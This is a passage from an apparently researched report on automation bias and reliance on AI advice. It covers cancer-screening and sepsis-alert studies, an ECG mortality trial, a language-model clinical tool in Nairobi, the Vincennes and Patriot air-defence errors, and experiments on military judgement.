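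MASAI changed the number of readers, the information on the screen and the instructions together, so its 29% gain can't be credited to any one of them. PRAIM, by contrast, kept both readers and still found more cancers. Its radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. (The other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway.) In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the AI acted as a separate reader, and the radiologists did not see its results while reading. According to Eisemann and colleagues, AI plus one radiologist found only 4% more cancers there than two radiologists. This suggests that much of the gain comes from pointing out a suspicious area after the radiologist has looked. However, the studies used different software and screened different women, and only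 a trial that randomly switched the circles, scores and triage on and off could separate their effects.

MASAI also leaves unclear how much the radiologists added to the AI, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. The radiologists certainly prevented false alarms. Of the first 2,875 women with a score of 10, they recalled 416, and half of those had cancer. They recalled fewer than two in five of the women with the special flag, even though they were meant to recall these women by default. Some of the women they cleared probably had cancer, since earlier studies of the same software version found that 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. Follow-up is needed to establish whether radiologists could have seen those tumours, or were right to clear mammograms that showed nothing definite. The same question remains open for the 1,156 safety-net alerts that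 radiologists rejected in PRAIM.

The case for a human reader is weaker for mammograms that AI rates as low-risk. PRAIM's radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, a simple way of dividing cases between AI and radiologists. Those 20 cancers would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with double reading. Recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had less than half as much to read.

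## AI warnings and advice during patient care

A patient on a hospital ward may become much sicker within hours, whereas a doubtful mammogram can wait a few days. Many hospitals therefore run software that continuously checks patients' records and alerts staff to anyone who seems to be in danger. Enough of these patients die for a trial to measure whether the alerts save lives.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

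Many of these alerts are for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival, but the early signs are vague.

More than half of American hospitals used Epic Systems' record software in 2021. The company's Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked these scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). But it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about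 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

Even the correct alerts were often of little use. The model caught 843 cases, but doctors gave antibiotics on time in 660 of them anyway. The alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic had reported much better results. Its own tests gave the model 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking scale from the chest X-ray experiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized.

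A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients supports this explanation. Gaskell's *Does AI Dull Our Decision Making?* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then feels more certain because of an alert may therefore be counting the same suspicion twice.

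Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Depending on the health system, the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

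False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. Because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more likely to be right.

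People who receive many false alerts tend to stop responding to alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. When nearly all alerts are false, it may be sensible for a nurse to ignore most of them to save time, but the nurse will then miss some of the true ones.

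Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version's alerts reduce deaths.

### Did TREWS save lives?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to develop another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). At one hospital, it replaced a pop-up that, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ damage. Clinicians using TREWS assess the patient and record whether they agree with the alert.

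Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS's results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert came before any antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also marked as high-risk. It also reported that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

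*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick and slow responses to TREWS, not hospitals with and without it. The results may also be confounded, because patients whose doctors responded quickly may have differed from the others in ways that affected their chances of survival.

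A made-up example shows how large a difference in death rates can arise just from which patients' alerts doctors confirm quickly. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis all trigger an alert. Half have obvious signs, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing signs, and 20% of them die. Doctors quickly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Even if quick confirmation helps nobody, 80 of the 600 patients who get it will die (13.3%), compared with 70 of the 400 who do not (17.5%), a gap of about 4 percentage points.

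Adams and colleagues' adjustment should remove part of such a gap, but hospital records do not capture everything. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts faster and also give better care in general. Confounding could also hide a benefit, if doctors respond fastest to patients who look close to death. A benefit from TREWS is plausible because earlier treatment helps, but the study cannot show how much of the 3.3 points the alert caused.

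Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured the effects of an alert in real care. One was a randomized trial in an emergency department in Thailand. With an AI alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the difference was 5.5 percentage points. The alert therefore sped up treatment, which is a better decision by most standards, but faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

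### A warning from an electrocardiogram

The best evidence that an AI warning can save lives comes from a randomized trial in Taiwan, reported by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 of their patients in emergency departments and on hospital wards. The AI system used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying.

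For patients in the intervention group, an AI report went into the medical record. If a patient's estimated risk of death was higher than that of 95% of a wider population, the responsible doctor also received a message warning that the patient was at high risk. About 10% of emergency and ward patients are above that level. Doctors received no report or warning for patients in the control group.

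In the intervention group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the overall result is only just statistically significant. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* puts the difference at about 7 deaths per 100 patients. If a tenth of the patients were high-risk, this difference would account for nearly all of the lives saved in the trial, which we would expect if the warning caused the benefit.

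Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the warnings saved lives. High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, and according to Topol, the alert typically led to a transfer to the intensive care unit and closer attention. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease when their doctors received the warning, compared with 2.4% when they did not, but this difference accounts for only about a third of the 7 deaths avoided per 100. The ECG seems to have indicated serious illness in general, leaving doctors to find out what was wrong.

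The trial's design may have biased the result in either direction. The same doctors treated both groups, so the warnings may have made them more alert to danger in control patients too, which would make the benefit look smaller. If patients in the warning group took intensive-care beds that control patients would otherwise have had, the benefit would look larger. Some of the researchers may profit from the software, which their institution has licensed to the computer maker Quanta. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, found no other randomized trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its main outcome, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

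### What made the alert actionable?

The ECG alert flagged about one patient in ten, compared with almost one in five for the original Epic model. It also warned of a more serious danger. The trial's figures imply that roughly a fifth of high-risk patients in the control group died within 90 days, while only 12% of the patients flagged by the Epic model had sepsis at all. The warning went to the doctor responsible for the patient, who could repeat the examination, order more frequent monitoring or ask for an intensive-care bed without having to accept a particular diagnosis.

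A similar kind of warning had no measurable effect in another randomized trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. The AI system looked for signs in the ECG that the heart was pumping out too little blood with each beat, which doctors usually check with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors ordered one for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, and death rates were also about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Even among patients the AI rated as high-risk, neither rate differed between the groups. Perhaps the doctors already suspected heart trouble in the patients who needed a scan, or perhaps they disregarded the AI reports. Either way, the warnings did not lead to more scans, so they had little chance of improving survival.

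### AI Consult in Nairobi

The alerts described so far predict danger from measurements. A language model can also check a clinician's whole plan, including the diagnosis and prescriptions. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a tool called AI Consult that does this. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without access to the tool.

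AI Consult read what the clinician entered in the patient's record and showed a coloured light at several points in the visit. Green meant it had found no problem, yellow meant it had advice the clinician could choose to read, and red meant a possible danger to the patient. The clinician had to look at the advice behind a red light before going on, but could still reject it. Most visits therefore went ahead with few interruptions, and unlike the doctors in the vignette trials, the clinician did not have to think of asking for help.

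Independent doctors then read the notes from a random sample of visits. They judged that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

The reduction in errors came from the software and a management campaign together, so a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller reduction. Early in the rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians, tracked how each clinician responded to the warnings, and rewarded good use. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool.

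Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda followed them up, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many complaints in primary care clear up without treatment, so only a very large study could detect the effect of better decisions on recovery. OpenAI, which sells the model, had a commercial interest in a good result, and some of its employees co-wrote the study.

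Another reason for caution is that the reviewers judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to record more may make their care look better than it was. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, the Nigerian study, tested for this at two clinics, where health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who examined the same patients at the clinics found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests also did not show that the health workers had detected significantly more disease. The Nairobi result may still be real, because the tool and the clinics were different, but it would be more convincing if doctors had examined the patients too.

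### How to phrase advice on treating sepsis

A sepsis alert leaves the doctor to choose the treatment, but researchers have also built AI systems that recommend treatments for sepsis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals had adopted none of these systems, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how doctors make such decisions. The paper adds that AI advice tends to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experienced doctors need it least.

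Members of the same group then tested what happens in difficult cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model that compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases in a database of intensive-care records. It considers 12 combinations of fluid treatment and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate among those similar cases. (Confounding may distort these rates as well, because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients.)

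On the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the model's recommendations appeared better than what the doctors had done. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

In late 2025, 228 American critical-care doctors worked through four to six complex vignettes based on real patients. For each one, they chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one form of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also had one case without advice, as a baseline. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan in advance without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

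| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. The recommended treatment came closest, but its 9-point lead could still be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between the forms was that doctors did better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid.

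Doctors who saw a recommended treatment did far better than the recommendations themselves. They adopted the exact plan about as often when it was poor as when it was good, so rejecting bad advice does not explain their better results. When the advice was poor, they chose a plan one step away from it, such as giving the recommended amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors, in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% when unaided, though this increase was not significant by itself. When the advice was good, they chose these neighbouring plans less often than when unaided. Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation. The simple model of reliance, in which a doctor either accepts or overrules the AI, does not account for it.

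One suggested explanation is that a surprising recommendation made doctors think again about the patient. Seven doctors wrote that the AI had this effect on them, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Seven is a small number, and the choice of cases may partly explain the adaptation. When the advice was poor, plans one step away from it were optimal far more often than plans further away, though with only six vignettes this could be a coincidence. If the best treatment had been at the other end of the range, moving towards the AI's plan would have made the decision worse.

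The other two formats were meant to leave doctors freer to think for themselves, but they seem to have had the opposite effect. Doctors who saw a list of options to consider chose those plans much more often than unaided doctors did, whether the list was good or poor. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses misled radiologists in a similar way. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose those treatments in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without advice. A warning against three plans also leaves at least 11 others to choose from, and 23 doctors commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

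For complex cases, advice should probably name one specific treatment and make it easy for the doctor to amend. The experiment supports naming one treatment over listing things to avoid, but it does not establish that one recommendation is better than two or three, because that difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Sivaraman and colleagues propose showing the single recommendation first and the alternatives only if the doctor asks for them, but they have not yet tested this design.

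## Two air-defence errors: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Crews who defend ships and troops against air attack may have only a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. In 1988 and 2003, American crews using two computerized air-defence systems got this decision wrong and killed civilians and friendly aircrew. Both systems followed fixed rules written by engineers rather than patterns learned from data, so the accidents don't show how accurate today's AI is. But official inquiries established what the machines displayed and what the crews did in response, and the public rarely gets such a record for newer systems.

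### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of the inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and comments by two senior commanders. Fogarty's team used the Aegis recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

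According to the inquiry, the Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats, at least one of which had fired on its helicopter. Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire on the boats, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed towards the ship.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
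| 10:17 | 47 | just after take-off | Detected the aircraft on radar |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire on the captain's decision |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | Reported that it was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Fired two missiles |

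The airliner was at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its assigned air corridor, when the first missile hit it. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Before he decided, one officer had stood up and called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

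### How the crew came to see a diving fighter

Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner replied throughout with a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But one operator briefly saw a Mode II code, a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

The operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas. His code reader picked up replies from a fixed distance and did not follow the selected aircraft, so it stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The inquiry concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner. He announced a possible F-14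 anyway, and a colleague added that label to the large screen in front of the commanders.

The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but officers had to read its current altitude from a smaller console display. Rogers was watching the boats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. He relied on his air-warfare officer, who relied on a petty officer calling out the aircraft's range and altitude, and shouting them by the end. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the console in front of the air-warfare officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The air-warfare officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

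Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer reported a descent because of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts what they see to fit what they expect. He was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The crew had heard warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The inquiry also offered a simpler possible explanation, that he confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

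The crew may also have mistaken another aircraft's speed for the airliner's. The inquiry's timeline shows that the system first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131. Two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. Crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis recorded about 380. The inquiry ruled out a duplicate track number on the data link between ships, but somebody could still have looked up the airliner's old number. The similar speeds may be a coincidence.

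Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it over the ship's voice circuit, an officer who treated the four reports as independent was committing correlation neglect. Their memories were also unreliable. The inquiry found that the 7,800 feet one man recalled matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

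The crew also radioed repeated warnings and gave too much weight to the lack of an answer, which they took as a sign of hostility. But the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. If a busy airline pilot is about as likely to stay silent as an attacker, silence does little to distinguish them.

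About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless. He took into account that it was emitting no fighter radar signals and that F-14s had a limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew recognized it as an airliner. But they had an easier task because they were not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for them.

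### Would the correct altitude have saved the airliner?

The inquiry's leaders disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item would have decided the outcome. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from his own system.

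When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14 ignoring his warnings, but he held fire because it was emitting no radar signals. By the time he fired, it was much closer and he had also heard that it was descending. Either change could have led him to fire, so the recordings cannot settle the disagreement between Crist and Crowe.

Aegis supplied the correct altitude and code, but a person still had to infer from them that the aircraft was an airliner. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had first entered this one as unknown and presumed hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore goes too far in stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft.

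Other parts of the official account changed or remain in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Pentagon first told the public the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, arguing that its boats had started the fight. But ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, pursuing the boats, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. That would weaken Crowe's case against Iran but would not affect the altitude data. A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655* also questions the emphasis on stress, focusing instead on how the crew was organized and the situation in which it worked.

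The inquiry supports part of that view. Rogers had reorganized his team for the Persian Gulf, giving the air-warfare officer the extra job of talking to headquarters by radio. The officer who normally coordinated the ship's air defence was inexperienced and worked largely as a console operator. Crist concluded that this arrangement removed a second check on the reports.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

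In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used the ground-based Patriot system to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. Patriot classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation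 missile coming directly at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

They queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might still have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The missing reply was also one reason Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile, so a crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of the missile symbol would have counted the same evidence twice.

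The crew had few other ways to check. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms. The British inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement, but that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

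Another battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, implies in the public summary of its classified report that Patriot had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

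### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Board still judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

As in cancer screening, false alarms could easily outnumber real threats. If a system recognized all nine missiles but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, and fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Patriot crews shot down far fewer than 41 friendly aircraft. The problem may have been worse for anti-radiation missiles, because if Iraq fired none, every warning of one was false, however accurate the software.

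The Board named three main failings. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft.

Too much autonomy, which is the cause SpaceNews took from the summary, is only part of the explanation. Army guidance from 2002 did make automatic engagement the default, so Patriot would fire unless a person stopped it. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring human approval did not help when the person approving had little reason, and no training, to doubt the screen.

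### Opposite errors and different remedies

The Vincennes crew acted on a false report although Aegis showed the correct altitude. This resembles automation neglect, but the officers never looked at the altitude reading, so they did not weigh it and reject it. They had also accepted a misleading military code from another piece of equipment. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a false classification from their system. This fits the usual picture of automation bias, except that the crew had little evidence against the classification.

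Kahn and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two services' training, which favoured human decisions in the Navy and the system's decisions in the Army. This explanation is plausible, and the British inquiry's account of Patriot training supports it. But the ships and batteries also differed in their displays, their targets and the fighting around them, and a few accidents are too little evidence to separate these causes in the way controlled tests of automation bias can.

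More time was more likely to help the Patriot crew than the crew of the Vincennes. A pause might have saved the Tornado, because better information was on its way. Rogers did hold fire while the aircraft came ten miles closer, but the report he received in that time was wrong.

After the Vincennes inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a code reader that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some approaching targets behave like airliners. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but his superiors had it withdrawn.

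The British inquiry led to recommendations to check every aircraft's IFF by radio query after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying them out. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, sharing more information between units and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

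Some of these faults were built into the equipment, which supports the argument in ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. But others were not built in, since the Army could have loaded the missing codes in Kuwait and Rogers chose how to organize his own team.

Giving Patriot's operators more control also assumes that they will be alert when they need to use it. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense.

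## Experiments on military judgement with AI advice

Unlike the accidents of 1988 and 2003, experiments let researchers give everyone the same problem and decide when the advice will be wrong. Few experiments on military decisions have involved serving personnel. Most have tested members of the public or cadets training to become officers.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised for five rounds with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

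In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they described the adviser.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people rely on AI too little when they know nothing about it, too much when they know a little, and about the right amount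 when they know a lot.

The rate of changed answers can't establish this, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected a mistake, and the rest made a right answer wrong. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of these changes corrected a mistake. However, few participants had that much background, so the estimates for this group are uncertain.

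The task was also close to guesswork for most people. Even during practice, with clear pictures and no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose little by taking advice, so trained operators may respond differently.

### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This comparison group included people from all nine countries.

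The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
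| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on AI more appropriately and were less prone to automation bias, which the medical experiments tested by planting mistakes in the advice.

The evidence on rejecting good advice is much weaker. The researchers counted a rejection, which they call algorithm aversion, whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. Their totals seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and had no reason to switch. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the AI was right in half of the 516, the 229 supposed rejections would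 be almost nine in ten of the rounds in which it was right. Cadets who identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice are unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often. The study therefore shows that cadets were harder to mislead, but it does not show how well they used good advice.

Random advice also makes stubbornness look like good judgement, because the AI was right only about half the time and a cadet who could identify most aircraft alone would do well to ignore it. But the cadets were not simply stubborn, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to how often the public did so. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, although the description had no bearing on the AI's accuracy in this experiment.

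Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. The groups also differed in nationality and in when they took the survey, and people became much more familiar with AI between 2022 and 2025.

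The cadets who took part may also have been unusually careful. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 45% completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. Misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody, and half of the participants finished within 12 minutes. The design could not test omission errors. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, and with officers later in their careers.

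### A robot's advice on drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference to AI in a simulated drone mission. The researchers tested 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online, and did not specifically recruit soldiers.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol had been on it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

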